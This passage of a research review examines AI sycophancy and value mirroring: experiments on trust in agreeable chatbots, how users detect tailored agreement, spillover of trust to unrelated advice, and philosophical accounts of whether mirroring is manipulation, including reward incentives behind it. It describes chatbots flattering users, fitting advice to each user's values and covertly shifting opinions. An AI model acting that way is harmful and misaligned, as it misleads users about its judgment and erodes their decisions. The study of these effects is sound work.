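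Naveed and Fain found no overall difference between personas in how often people changed their opinions, which happened in about 37 percent of discussions. This may still be compatible with the larger study. Opinions moved away from neutral in 28 percent of discussions with the default persona and 19 percent of those with the accuracy-first one, as would be expected from Rathje and colleagues' results. Confidence fell in 14 percent of discussions with the accuracy-first persona and 4 percent of those with the default. An assistant that raises objections may therefore leave people less sure of themselves even if it rarely changes their minds.

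### Four explanations for the extra trust

An agreeable chatbot could gain trust in at least four ways, and a different experiment would isolate each one:

| Explanation | Why trust differs | Experiment that would isolate it |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity | The chatbot seems to share the user's values | Change the values it expresses but keep its verdict and tone |
| Pleasure at being validated | Approval feels good, and the user credits the chatbot | Add or remove praise but keep the arguments |
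| Confirmation taken as accuracy | The user is sure of being right, so agreement looks like competence | Compare users who are sure of their view with users who are not |
| Dislike of being contradicted | The user marks down a chatbot that objects | Add a neutral chatbot |

The effect of similarity is the hardest to isolate in these studies. A model that tells someone they were right to miss a party may appear to share their values or may just seem kind. The best evidence that similarity raises trust still comes from experiments that assigned a chatbot's opinion or manipulated its similarity. A useful test with fitted chatbots would have one disapprove of a user's action in the user's own moral terms, for example by telling someone who values loyalty that they had let a friend down. If perceived value similarity matters by itself, users should keep more trust in that chatbot than in one that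 disapproves in unfamiliar terms.

Cheng and colleagues measured moral trust and performance trust separately. Shared values are mainly evidence of good intentions, so a user who reasoned carefully from similarity would raise their moral trust much more than their performance trust. In the live chat, the two rose almost equally, by 0.45 and 0.43 points. Either participants formed a general good impression and applied it to every item, or something other than similarity also made the model seem capable.

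Confirmation is one possible explanation. A person who is fairly sure of a claim has reason to think better of a source that repeats it, as in the example of the newspaper and the tax. If people reason like the newspaper's reader, they should gain more trust when they are more confident of the claim. The reader who was 80 percent sure raised the probability that the newspaper was good from 0.50 to 0.59. One who was 95 percent sure would raise it to 0.62, and one who had no idea whether the claim was true would leave it at 0.50. Naveed and Fain asked participants how confident they were before each discussion, so an experiment like theirs could test this prediction.

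The evidence for confirmation is mixed. Participants in the political experiments rated the agreeable chatbot as less biased, which supports it. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' live chat also described the approving model as "objective" and "fair", but the preprint reports that they mentioned objectivity about as often after talking to the disapproving model, so approval didn't noticeably increase this impression. The results may differ because the political experiments asked for ratings, while Cheng and colleagues searched participants' written comments, which can miss impressions that people don't think to mention.

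In the second experiment with imagined disputes, approval had a stronger effect on participants who thought the adviser more objective. They became surer that they were in the right and less willing to make amends. The researchers measured perceived objectivity rather than assigning it, so participants may have called the adviser objective because it had persuaded them.

There is evidence that people enjoy sycophantic chatbots because they like being validated. Rathje and colleagues separated a sycophantic chatbot's validation of the user from the facts it offered, and found that validation drove enjoyment while one-sided facts made users' views more extreme and certain. In five preregistered studies with 3,075 participants, *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, similarly found that sycophantic AI provides emotional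 support and immediately boosts users' esteem. If enjoyment leads to trust, praise could raise trust without any shift in opinion, but testing this would require an experiment that varies only praise and measures trust.

### Reward for agreement or penalty for opposition

Dislike of contradiction is easier to test, because a neutral chatbot divides the trust gap into two parts. Let A, N and O be the average trust in an agreeing, a neutral and an opposing chatbot. Then

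A − O = (A − N) + (N − O)

The first part is the trust gained from agreement, and the second is the trust lost from opposition. Cheng and colleagues' live chat shows only the total of the two, which was 0.43 points for performance trust.

*Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) provides all three averages. Its 83 participants prepared for an online discussion by talking to a chatbot that reinforced their opinion, opposed it or took a balanced position. Average trust was 5.17 for the reinforcing chatbot, 5.49 for the balanced one and 4.56 for the opposing one. This gives

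0.61 = −0.32 + 0.93

The balanced chatbot scored higher than the reinforcing one, so the entire gap between agreement and opposition came from opposition lowering the score. The 0.32 difference between the balanced and reinforcing chatbots could be due to chance. If the groups were equal in size, the 95 percent confidence interval for the effect of agreement, compared with balance, runs from about −0.75 to 0.1, which is consistent with a small increase but not a large one.

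Participants complained that the opposing chatbot was rigid and inconsistent in its stance, so one that argued better might have lost less trust. Some participants may also have taken the balanced chatbot's replies as mild approval, as people did when Cheng and colleagues tested neutral replies.

Still, this result fits those from larger samples. In Stray and colleagues' study of political answers, people approved of balanced answers nearly as much as answers that took their side. Naveed and Fain's participants showed no detectable extra trust in the sycophantic personas and less trust in the persona that objected most readily. Together, these studies suggest that an assistant loses more trust by opposing its users than it gains by agreeing with them.

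The penalty also seems to depend on how an assistant disagrees. In the first experiment with imagined disputes, Cheng and colleagues wrote each reply in two styles, one machine-like and one warm and informal, like a close friend. The approving reply earned 0.61 points more moral trust than the disapproving one, but warmth reduced this advantage by 0.57 points. If the 0.61 figure describes the machine-like replies, as is usual in such analyses, approval earned almost no extra moral trust when both replies were warm. The estimated reduction is imprecise, with a confidence interval from almost zero to 1.14 points. Warmth did not have the same clear effect on performance trust, and it did not significantly change how far the replies convinced people that they were in the right.

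## Do users notice the mirroring?

An assistant's warmth may reduce the penalty for disagreeing, but it can also make agreement look suspicious. Users who realise that an assistant is fitting its answers to them should no longer take its agreement as a sign of shared values. However, users can easily notice that an assistant agrees with them without noticing that it would also have agreed with the opposite view, which is harder to detect.

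### Agreement with and without compliments

Sun and Wang (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, varied agreement and friendliness separately. They had 224 Americans discuss self-driving cars with a chatbot running on GPT-4o, for about six minutes on average. The chatbot outlined benefits and concerns, then asked for the participant's opinion. One version then took the participant's side, stressing only benefits to supporters and only risks to sceptics, while another kept presenting both. Each version used either a warm tone, with compliments such as "That's an excellent point!", or a neutral, professional one.

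Participants then rated whether the chatbot had seemed artificial, insincere or as if it was pretending in order to please. The researchers reversed these ratings to get a score for authenticity from 1 to 7:

| Tone | Took the participant's side | Presented both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Complimentary | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral | 4.09 | 3.71 |

Taking the participant's side made the complimentary chatbot seem less authentic, by about a third of a standard deviation, and the neutral one more authentic, by about a quarter. This interaction between tone and agreement explained only about 2 percent of the variation in perceived authenticity that the other factors did not explain. Judging by the standard errors, neither effect is clear on its own, but the difference between them is statistically significant (p = 0.033).

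The evidence on trust is less direct. Sun and Wang used mediation analysis to estimate how much the chatbot's agreement with participants affected their trust in its reliability and expertise by changing how authentic it seemed. This indirect effect was 0.16 points lower on a seven-point scale when the chatbot was complimentary than when it was neutral (95 percent confidence interval 0.01 to 0.37). Like the earlier mediation analyses, this one can't show that seeming authentic caused the trust.

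In both tones, participants also felt less irritated and looked for fewer flaws when the chatbot agreed with them, and those who were less irritated trusted it more. A flattering chatbot that mirrors its users may therefore gain trust by not annoying them but lose some by seeming fake.

Participants barely noticed the adaptation. When asked whether the chatbot's opinions had shifted to match theirs, they averaged 4.58 out of 7 if it had taken their side and 4.01 if it had stayed balanced. They also saw little difference in tone, rating the complimentary chatbot 4.97 for friendliness and the neutral one 4.81. A sharper contrast in tone might have produced larger effects.

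In written comments, 26 people who had talked to the complimentary chatbot that took their side were sceptical of it, nearly half of that group if the four groups were equal in size. One compared it to a "yes man". A man whose neutral chatbot had taken his side noticed the agreement but doubted that anyone had programmed the chatbot to agree, writing, "I think I was making good points about the future of driverless cars."

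### Questions with a right answer

An earlier experiment used factual questions, where agreeing with the user could be plainly wrong. Carro (2024), in *Flattering to Deceive*, gave 50 people the standard ChatGPT of the time and 50 a custom version told to agree with whatever they said. Participants answered three questions, such as what month Napoleon died. For each, they gave a first answer, then a final answer after a chance to consult the chatbot. They had to use the chatbot for the first question but could skip it for the other two.

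Of the 50 participants given standard ChatGPT, 47 used it and followed its answer every time, compared with 29 of the 50 given the sycophantic version. Self-reported trust in language models rose in the standard group and fell in the sycophantic group, though by no more than one point on any item of a five-point scale.

Carro showed the correct answers to half of each group. Among people with the sycophantic chatbot, trust fell significantly if they saw the answers (p = 0.0016) but not if they didn't (p = 0.26). Some of those who never saw the answers still became suspicious. Of the 16 among them who followed the chatbot on all three questions, 15 said its responses were unreliable, and 12 said this was because it agreed with them.

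These 16 people may not have been relying on the chatbot. When a chatbot endorses someone's first answer, following it means keeping that answer, so the behavioural measure can count people as trusting the chatbot when they were trusting their own judgment.

The experiment has other weaknesses. Carro excluded 70 of 170 participants, including people whose sycophantic chatbot had malfunctioned and given accurate answers, which may have made the two groups less comparable. Carro acknowledges that the chatbot's agreement was highly exaggerated, so people may have been reacting to its tone. Standard ChatGPT could also correct mistakes, so the two chatbots differed in accuracy as well as in sycophancy.

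Subtler agreement can escape notice even when people can see that a task is going badly. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 beginners in machine learning to repair two faulty prediction programs, using a different chatbot for each. The chatbots were designed to be similar, except that one endorsed participants' misconceptions and the other corrected them. Participants could check the programs' accuracy scores as they worked. They did worse with the sycophantic chatbot but rated both as about equally helpful and reliable.

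When interviewers asked whether the chatbots had differed, seven people described something related to sycophancy, five mentioned other differences such as formatting, and 12 had noticed nothing. Some blamed themselves. One thought the sycophantic chatbot had offered no alternative ideas because they hadn't asked open-ended questions. People who used chatbots often were no more likely to notice, although such a difference could easily go undetected in a sample of 24.

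### How users catch a sycophantic chatbot

Outside the laboratory, people who suspect sycophancy have worked out their own ways to check for it. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the Reddit forum r/ChatGPT, written by 54,014 users between July and December 2025. Users described four main ways of detecting it:

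- They noticed stock praise, such as a reply that opens by calling an ordinary question "Beautiful" or "Perfect".
- They tested the chatbot on something they could judge themselves. One user pitched weak business ideas to see whether it would object, and others pretended to be someone else.
- They compared its answers with those of other chatbots, earlier versions of ChatGPT, search engines or books.
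- They looked for contradictions, for example by rewording a question or pushing back to see whether the answer changed.

The study can't show how many users notice sycophancy. It collected discussions by searching for 73 related words, so people who had never noticed it were unlikely to appear. In the posts, many users who caught it had set a trap for the AI or consulted another source.

Onlookers can recognise blatant sycophancy from a single transcript. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026) reports two studies in which 586 people each read someone else's conversation with a chatbot about a moral or personal matter. The researchers had told the chatbot either to agree with and flatter the user or to challenge them. Readers gave the flattering chatbot higher scores for uncritical agreement, fawning and excitement.

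Of the three traits, excitement was associated with favourable impressions of the chatbot among readers and fawning with unfavourable ones, while the results for uncritical agreement were mixed. This fits Sun and Wang's finding that agreement seems less authentic when it comes with compliments. The results also suggest that a chatbot could avoid much of the bad impression if it stopped flattering users but kept agreeing with them.

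### Why value mirroring is hard to see from inside one conversation

Suppose a woman asks an assistant whether to turn down a job abroad to look after her father. She writes about duty, and the assistant replies that few people regret honouring the obligation to care for a parent. Another woman in the same position writes about independence, and the assistant tells her that a good father would want her to live her own life. Both answers are sensible, and neither contains obvious flattery. Only someone who saw both would know that the assistant had matched its advice to each woman's values.

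Neither woman has a known correct answer to check the assistant's reply against, whereas Carro's participants could learn when Napoleon died, and the user with the business ideas already knew the ideas were weak. People seldom bring an assistant a moral view they know is wrong. To someone who sincerely holds a view, agreement looks like a correct answer, as it did to the man who thought he was making good points.

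The daughter who values duty could ask another chatbot, but it may mirror her too if she describes the problem in the same words. A better check is to run a reversal test herself by pretending to hold the opposite view, but she would have to suspect mirroring to think of it. Even then, a memory profile could reveal who she is.

Sun and Wang's participants could compare the chatbot's position before and after they gave their opinion, because it began with a balanced overview and shifted only afterward. Many users can't make that comparison. An assistant that already knows a user's views from memory can agree with them from the start, so there is no shift to notice. An assistant that only frames an issue in the user's moral terms may not take a position at all, so there may be no change to notice either.

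Tone is also a poor guide to how sycophantic an AI is. Naveed and Fain found that their mildly and strongly sycophantic personas each validated users in 94 percent of replies, but the strongly sycophantic one accepted users' assumptions more often (72 percent of replies, compared with 59 percent). A user who judged the two by how supportive they sounded would have missed this difference.

Many people also expect a machine to be neutral, or at least to correct them. One participant in Bo and colleagues' study assumed a chatbot would tell them if they were wrong. Someone who expects this will take agreement as the result of an impartial check. In Cheng and colleagues' live chat, participants called the approving model objective about as often as the disapproving one.

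Direct evidence on value mirroring is still scarce. Sun and Wang's experiment comes closest, but its topic, self-driving cars, raises factual questions about safety as well as questions of value, and its chatbot matched participants' opinions, not their moral language. To test whether users notice mirroring, researchers would need to have an assistant mirror participants' values without flattering them, then ask participants how it would have answered someone who disagreed with them.

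### When people notice and don't mind

Recognising sycophancy doesn't always reduce trust. Chandra and colleagues quote a chatbot user who described it as "manipulating you, just not in a bad way". In Noshin and colleagues' data, about 10 percent of discussions expressed positive feelings about sycophancy or related behaviour, and roughly the same share expressed serious concerns. These figures are rough because the researchers estimated them by counting emotional words.

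Users who welcomed the validation included people dealing with trauma, low self-esteem or isolation. Some compared it to "unconditional positive regard", the psychotherapist Carl Rogers's term for accepting a client without judgment. *I had nobody to turn to* (2026), a study of LGBTQ+ people who use chatbots for health and relationship advice, similarly found that some participants disliked a chatbot that acted as a "yes man", while others valued affirmation because they had no comparable support from people.

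Such users may understand what the chatbot is doing. Someone can rely on it for comfort without relying on its judgment, and may be right to do so. The danger is that they also come to treat its approval as an assessment. ChatGPT's praise had convinced one Reddit user that a project would succeed. After learning that the praise was sycophantic, they lost all motivation and gave it up.

Warning users about sycophancy has a limited effect. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict with a chatbot that always took their side. Some saw a banner throughout the chat warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. Compared with no banner, the warning lowered moral trust by 0.18 standard deviations and performance trust by 0.11. People who saw it felt just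 as understood and validated, and the researchers found no reliable change in how far they thought they were in the right. However, the warning was general and didn't show participants that the chatbot had tailored its answers to them.

People may also take sycophancy into account without mentioning it. In an experiment reported in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), 1,510 people each made ten decisions, such as how much money to give a stranger. They first said which way they were leaning, then made some decisions alone and others after talking to a chatbot. On average, 62 percent of the ordinary chatbot's arguments favoured the participant's initial leaning. Yet after talking to it, people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than when they decided alone.

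A chatbot told to be more sycophantic favoured the participant's side in 77 percent of its arguments and brought people no closer together. Participants rated it 0.07 points less useful on a five-point scale. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect some sycophancy and correct for it, but don't fully correct for more than they are used to. In support of this, the ordinary chatbot brought people who used AI at least weekly closer together than it did less frequent users.

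The researchers inferred this correction from people's decisions and didn't measure what those people expected from the chatbot. The ordinary chatbot also gave many opposing arguments, which could have changed people's minds even if they thought it was impartial. A known slant is also harder to correct for when an assistant mirrors the user's values, because the user has to know how strongly it is leaning towards them, and a single conversation gives little evidence of this.

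## Does the trust carry over to other decisions?

An assistant that agrees with someone about immigration has given them no evidence that it understands pensions. If they trust its pension advice more because of that agreement, the mistake could cost them money. *Would You Go to a Republican Doctor* (Sharot and Sunstein, 2018) gives a similar example. A friend recommends a dermatologist who trained at the best hospital in the country, then mentions having met the doctor at the Republican convention. The doctor's politics don't indicate skill, but may still affect whether the listener books an appointment.

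The halo effect is the tendency of a good impression in one area to improve judgments in another. If shared politics has this effect, an assistant could earn a user's trust on questions where agreement is easy and keep it on questions where only competence matters.

### Like-minded strangers and the shape task

Marks, Copland and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Epistemic spillovers* with a task unrelated to politics. In the first stage, American participants said whether they agreed with political statements, such as that a lower voting age would interest young people in politics. Between statements, they guessed whether coloured shapes were "blaps", a category the researchers had made up. No rule defined a blap, so participants were right only about half the time.

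After each guess or opinion, participants saw the answer of one of four sources, which were presented as people who had done the task earlier but were actually programs. On the shapes, participants also learned whether the source was right. Two sources agreed with the participant on 80 percent of the political statements and two on 20 percent. In each pair, one source was right on 80 percent of the shapes and the other on 50 percent, no better than guessing. Participants saw 20 political answers and 20 shape answers from each source.

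The second stage had only shapes, 120 of them, and no feedback. Participants made a guess, chose which of two sources to consult, saw its answer and could then change their own. They expected a bonus for doing well. Marks and colleagues ran the experiment twice, with 97 and 101 people reaching the second stage:

| Source | Share of consultations | Rated competence at shapes (0 to 100) | Participant changed answer when source disagreed |
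|---|---|---|---|
| Similar politics, 80% accurate | 33%, 33% | 75, 72 | 62%, 58% |
| Similar politics, 50% accurate | 30%, 27% | 69, 67 | 57%, 45% |
| Different politics, 80% accurate | 24%, 23% | 63, 62 | 58%, 52% |
| Different politics, 50% accurate | 13%, 18% | 56, 58 | 42%, 41% |

Political similarity influenced people's choice of source more than accuracy did. The two like-minded sources received 63 percent of consultations in the first experiment and 60 percent in the second, compared with 57 and 56 percent for the two accurate sources. In both experiments, participants rated the like-minded guesser as more competent than the accurate source with different politics. They also consulted the guesser more often, but that difference was statistically significant only in the first experiment (p = 0.038, compared with 0.11 in the second).

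Based on the sources' accuracy rates, participants' choices would have shown them a right answer about 67 percent of the time. Choosing between the two sources at random would have given 65 percent, and always choosing the more accurate one would have given 75 percent. Politics probably explains only part of the shortfall from 75 percent, because 20 answers are not much to judge a source by.

Once participants had consulted a source, its accuracy influenced their answers at least as much as its politics did. In the second experiment, they changed their answer about 55 percent of the time when an accurate source disagreed and 43 percent when one that was guessing did. The gap between politically like-minded and opposed sources was only about 5 points. Shared politics therefore had a clearer effect on whom people asked than on whether they took the advice.

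The experiments may overstate the role of politics. To reach the second stage, participants had to identify which sources were more similar to them in at least 11 of 12 comparisons. This excluded 37 percent of people in the first experiment and 46 percent in the second. Participants did not have to pass a similar test on which sources were accurate, so those who remained may have paid unusual attention to politics.

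Each like-minded source was a program that agreed with the participant on four out of five political statements, whatever the participant believed. This tailored agreement raised participants' opinion of the source's skill at an unrelated task. But participants thought the answers came from people who had given them earlier and so couldn't have adapted them to anyone. A chatbot user has more reason to suspect that agreement is tailored.

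### Giving a like-minded AI more access

Li and Xu ran the closest equivalent study with AI advisers. Their participants favoured the like-minded adviser even on factual questions. But the decisions were imaginary, and unlike the people judging shapes, the participants had no record of either adviser's accuracy.

In *How do people react to political bias in generative Artificial Intelligence?*, Messer (2025) ran three experiments in which a total of 513 people responded to politically slanted text and images generated by an AI. Those who thought the slant matched their own politics accepted the AI more readily and relied on it more. They were also more willing to give it access to sensitive functions on their smartphones and to endorse its use in approving loans and moderating social media.

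Phone access is the clearest case of trust carrying over, because an AI's politics don't indicate how safely it handles private data. But for moderation, users have some reason to prefer an AI that shares their politics, because it may well remove the posts they want removed.

Messer thinks people treat the AI as a social actor and take a political match as a sign that it is objective. The first experiment in *Artificial Ideologies* supported the same explanation for why people are willing to let a like-minded AI make decisions. But Messer's result is based on the match participants perceived, and someone who already likes an AI may be more likely both to see it as like-minded and to give it access.

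### The kidney experiment

People who prefer a like-minded adviser aren't necessarily more influenced by it. In *How does Value Similarity affect Human Reliance in AI-Assisted Ethical Decision Making?*, Narayanan, Yu and colleagues (2023) gave online workers dilemmas about who should receive a kidney. They randomly assigned each worker to get no AI recommendations, recommendations from an AI with values similar to the worker's own, or recommendations from an AI with different values.

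The dissimilar AI had more effect on decisions overall. When the person and the AI disagreed, however, people changed their decision more often for the similar one. Both results can hold because an adviser's total influence depends on two rates:

share of decisions changed = share of cases with disagreement × share of disagreements in which the person gives way

Suppose a similar AI disagrees with someone in 10 cases out of 100 and they give way in 4 of them, while a dissimilar AI disagrees in 50 and they give way in 10. The similar AI prevails in 40 percent of disagreements and the dissimilar one in only 20 percent, but the dissimilar AI changes more than twice as many decisions. (These numbers are invented.)

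Grgić-Hlača, Castelluccia and Gummadi, in *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines*, found the same pattern when the similarity was in mistakes instead of values. Their 901 participants estimated people's ages, predicted whether defendants would reoffend or guessed whether speed daters wanted to meet again, with money at stake. The researchers compared equally accurate decision aids, some of which erred on questions that people usually get wrong and others on questions that most people find easy.

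People thought the aids with human-like errors were more accurate and more useful, and more often changed their decisions when these aids disagreed with them. The other aids still changed more decisions overall because they disagreed more often. They also improved people's accuracy slightly more, but fell further short of their potential because people were less willing to accept their corrections.

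The kidney experiment also complicates the usual account of similarity-based trust. Narayanan and colleagues found that how similar people thought the AI was to them didn't explain the effect. They attribute it to the values the AI displayed through its recommendations.

One possible reason is that similar and dissimilar AIs disagree with the user about different cases. An AI that shares the user's priorities will disagree mainly when two patients have almost equal claims by the user's own standards. A dissimilar AI will also disagree when the user is sure. People might then defer to the similar AI more often because they were less sure in the cases where it disagreed, even if they trusted both equally.

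An assistant that always mirrored its user's values would never disagree about who should get the kidney, so it wouldn't change any of these decisions. Any influence it gained by agreeing would have to appear in other decisions, for example when the user later asked it about a mortgage or a drug's side effects.

### What a warning of political bias does

Another way to test whether political fit affects influence is to keep the AI the same and change what people believe about its politics. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) did this with 2,144 Americans. Each participant held a belief about economic policy that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT, running on GPT-4.1, then tried to change their minds over three rounds of conversation.

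Before the conversation, some participants read a warning that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards sources favouring the party they opposed. A stronger version included a photograph of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, with a politician from that party. Agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 without a warning and by 0.86 points with the stronger warning, a 28 percent reduction in persuasion (95 percent confidence interval 16 to 40). The share of people who completely reversed their view was 34.4 percent without a warning and 22.1 percent with the stronger one.

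Participants who saw the stronger warning wrote more and argued back more than the unwarned group. The warning also lowered their trust in AI chatbots in general as sources of reliable information, by 0.10 standard deviations. The effect is small, but it suggests that distrust can spread from a political complaint about one product to chatbots as a whole.

No group read that ChatGPT favoured their own party, so the experiment measures how much influence an AI loses by seeming to be on the other side, but not whether it gains any by seeming to be on the user's side. Some of the loss may be reasonable, since a bias against someone's party is relevant to advice about taxes or trade but not to advice about shapes. Even after the stronger warning, ChatGPT kept nearly three quarters of its persuasive effect.

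### Influence without shared politics

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) found that people moved towards a model's bias even when it opposed their politics. They assigned each of 299 Democrats and Republicans a version of GPT-3.5 secretly instructed to be liberal, conservative or neutral. In one task, participants acted as a city's mayor and divided money between education, welfare, public safety and services for veterans. They showed the model their budget, discussed it and then submitted a final version.

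Democrats who talked to the conservative model cut education's share of the budget by 5.7 percentage points on average and raised the share for veterans' services by 5.5 points. Republicans who talked to the liberal model cut public safety by 6.6 points and raised education by 5.0. Each group's largest changes came after talking to the model that opposed its party, although Fisher and colleagues write in their discussion that models on the participant's own side had even stronger effects. In Eder and colleagues' experiment, chatbots with opposing views also changed opinions more than like-minded ones.

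The biased models used similar persuasive techniques to the neutral one but stressed different considerations. The conservative model talked about citizens' safety and veterans' sacrifices, and the liberal one about equity and vulnerable residents. About 54 percent of people with a biased model recognised the bias, but Fisher and colleagues found no sign that recognising it protected them. They caution that the sample may have been too small to detect a difference.

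These results are compatible with DiGiuseppe and Robison's, because believing that an AI is on the other side can weaken its influence without removing most of it. Fisher and colleagues also told nobody about the bias in advance, so participants had no particular reason to be on guard at the start.

An assistant can affect its users' values even when it takes no side. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) had 200 Americans advise people facing real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better job in another city when a partner prefers to stay. Some first discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The researchers had told the models to help with the reasoning but not to recommend anything or argue for any value. The others read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations. Everyone then completed a standard values questionnaire.

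Compared with the readers, people who had talked to a model gave more weight to personal interests relative to social ones, mostly because they rated values such as achievement more highly. The difference was between 0.37 and 0.51 standard deviations, depending on the model, and had disappeared by the next dilemma, which participants handled without AI. The conversations took longer than the reading, so the extra time spent thinking about the problem could account for some of the difference.

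Users' ratings of the models, including moral trust and performance trust, did not significantly predict whose values shifted. With 150 people in the conversation groups, the study could have missed a modest link. Still, trust may be a poor guide to how far an assistant has influenced someone. Mirroring doesn't seem to explain the shift, since it should have reinforced each person's existing priorities, and all three models moved people in the same direction. But the shift does mean that users may rate an assistant's values as similar to theirs after a conversation partly because their own values changed.

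### How much influence does agreement buy?

To show that agreement with an AI buys influence over unrelated decisions, an experiment would need an AI adviser, a decision on which shared values are no guide to competence, and a record of what people did. None of these studies has all three:

| Study | Like-minded or opposed adviser | Decision unrelated to the shared views? | What the researchers measured |
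|---|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues | Supposed people | Yes | Whom people consulted and whether they changed their answers |
| Li and Xu | AI, in imagined scenarios | Yes, for factual questions | Willingness to seek and adopt advice |
| Messer | AI | Yes for phone access, less so for moderation | Acceptance, reliance and willingness to give access |
| Narayanan and colleagues | AI | No | Decisions in hypothetical kidney cases |
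| DiGiuseppe and Robison | AI | No | Stated beliefs |
| Fisher and colleagues | AI | No | Stated opinions and a mock budget |

Marks and colleagues provide fairly strong evidence that shared politics makes a source seem more competent, because they controlled both similarity and accuracy and found the effect twice. The evidence that people carry this trust over to an AI is weaker, since it consists mainly of what they say they would do. The ideological fit studies included a real donation, but didn't show that people followed a like-minded chatbot more than an opposed one.

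It is even less certain that agreement increases an AI's total influence. People defer more often to a similar adviser when the two disagree, but such an adviser disagrees with them less often. Models with opposing politics can also change people's opinions and budget decisions. Agreement is therefore most likely to affect which assistant people consult and how they treat its advice on subjects where they have no view of their own.

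A version of the shape experiment with a chatbot could test this directly. One assistant would mirror each participant's politics and another would stay neutral. Both would then give the same mixture of good and bad advice on a topic such as savings accounts, with participants' own money at stake. If people took more of the bad advice from the mirroring assistant, agreement would have given it influence that its competence did not justify.

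## Is value mirroring manipulation?

Suppose an assistant echoes a user's politics for months and then gives them bad advice about their savings, which they follow because they have come to trust the assistant. Whether the assistant has manipulated the user depends on what manipulation is, which philosophers disagree about. They usually distinguish it from rational persuasion, which works by giving people good reasons, and from coercion, which leaves people only one acceptable choice. In *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, last revised 2026), Robert Noggle sorts most accounts into three groups, which treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as a kind of trickery, or as a kind of pressure.

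### Four accounts of manipulation

Taken literally, the idea that manipulation bypasses reason covers little beyond imaginary cases, such as subliminal advertising that always works. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum defend a more useful definition of manipulation as hidden influence, which affects people in ways they aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. Value mirroring often fits this definition because users don't see what the assistant tells people with other values. But most people would also call guilt trips and nagging manipulation, even though these are usually obvious to their targets.

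A manipulator can also leave the target's reasoning intact. Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, imagines someone who plans to tell an outrageous lie in two months. To make sure the victim believes it, they spend those months giving sound advice and making true, easily checked claims. The victim has good reasons to follow each piece of advice, yet Gorin thinks the adviser is manipulating them throughout. Similarly, the simulated users in Chandra and colleagues' study reasoned without error, and a sycophantic chatbot still misled some of them.

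On trickery accounts, a manipulator gets someone to adopt a faulty mental state, such as a false belief, an unwarranted emotion or a fixation on something unimportant. Philosophers who hold this view disagree about whether the manipulator must regard the state as faulty or whether it is enough that it really is. This difference matters for AI because an assistant may have no view on whether the user's mental state is faulty. When an assistant fits its agreement to a user, for example, the user may well be wrong to conclude that it shares their values, whether or not the assistant regards that conclusion as wrong.

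Pressure accounts concern the penalties a manipulator imposes on people who don't go along, as when a doctor makes it clear that refusing a drug will cause upset. Value mirroring makes a conversation more pleasant and doesn't usually penalize refusal, so these accounts seldom apply to it. They would apply if an assistant turned cold whenever the user rejected its advice.

The philosopher Michael Klenk proposes a fourth account. According to Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, someone acts manipulatively if and only if two conditions hold:

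- They aim to get another person to do, think or feel something by a particular method.
- They disregard whether that method reveals to the person any reasons there are for doing, thinking or feeling it.

Klenk gives the example of a car salesperson who appeals to a buyer's pride by asking what their colleagues would think of the car. The hidden-influence account implies that this isn't manipulation if the buyer notices the tactic, even though the salesperson does the same thing whether or not the buyer notices. Klenk objects that this makes manipulation depend on the buyer's alertness when it should depend on the salesperson's conduct.

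In *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk (2024) calls this kind of influence indifferent. Klenk's earlier term was "careless", but that suggested laziness, and many manipulators plan with great care. Klenk also no longer requires that anyone intend the influence, only that it have a function. For example, a video site's recommendation system has the function of keeping people watching, and it selects videos for that effect whether or not they give anyone a reason to watch.

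### Four marks of manipulation by AI

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan et al., 2023) draws on this literature to describe four features that a definition of manipulation by AI could use, each with its own difficulty.

| Mark | What it means | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Influencing people in this way increases the system's reward in training | A system may never act on an incentive it has |
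| Intent | The system behaves as if it were planning how the influence will serve some objective | Researchers have no agreed way to measure this |
| Covertness | The person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them | People can be ignorant of many things about a system, and it isn't clear which of them count |
| Harm | The influence leaves the person worse off | Judging which changes in belief are harmful is politically contentious |

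Carroll and colleagues don't combine these marks into a single definition, though they think that covertness is probably necessary.

They describe a way to identify incentives with a diagram of causes. A system has an incentive to bring about some effect if a path runs from its actions, through that effect, to its reward. For value mirroring, the path would be:

assistant's answer → rater's impression of shared values → high rating → reward

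Raters may reward agreement because they trust an assistant that seems to share their values, or simply because they enjoy hearing their own opinions. In the second case, training rewards agreement without rewarding the trust that comes with it. Either could produce the same assistant, so we can't tell from its answers alone which incentive it had.

### An argument that mirroring manipulates

The case against value mirroring can be put as an argument with four premises:

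1. Users take shared values as evidence that an assistant is trustworthy.
2. Agreement fitted to the user provides little such evidence.
3. Users don't know that the agreement is fitted.
4. A process that rewards the resulting approval shaped the assistant.
5. Therefore, the assistant's influence on them is manipulative.

The conclusion that value mirroring is manipulation requires a further assumption about what manipulation is. The indifference account supplies one most directly. On that account, the assistant's influence is manipulative if it mirrors users because this wins approval, and not because it helps them see their reasons. A trickery account supplies another, provided that giving the user a false belief is enough, even if nobody regards the belief as false.

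The first premise has some experimental support, since people trust an AI more when it shares their views than when it opposes them. But they trust a balanced AI almost as much, so mirroring may gain an assistant little extra trust. That limits the damage mirroring can do, though it can still be manipulative even when it fails.

### Did the user ask for it?

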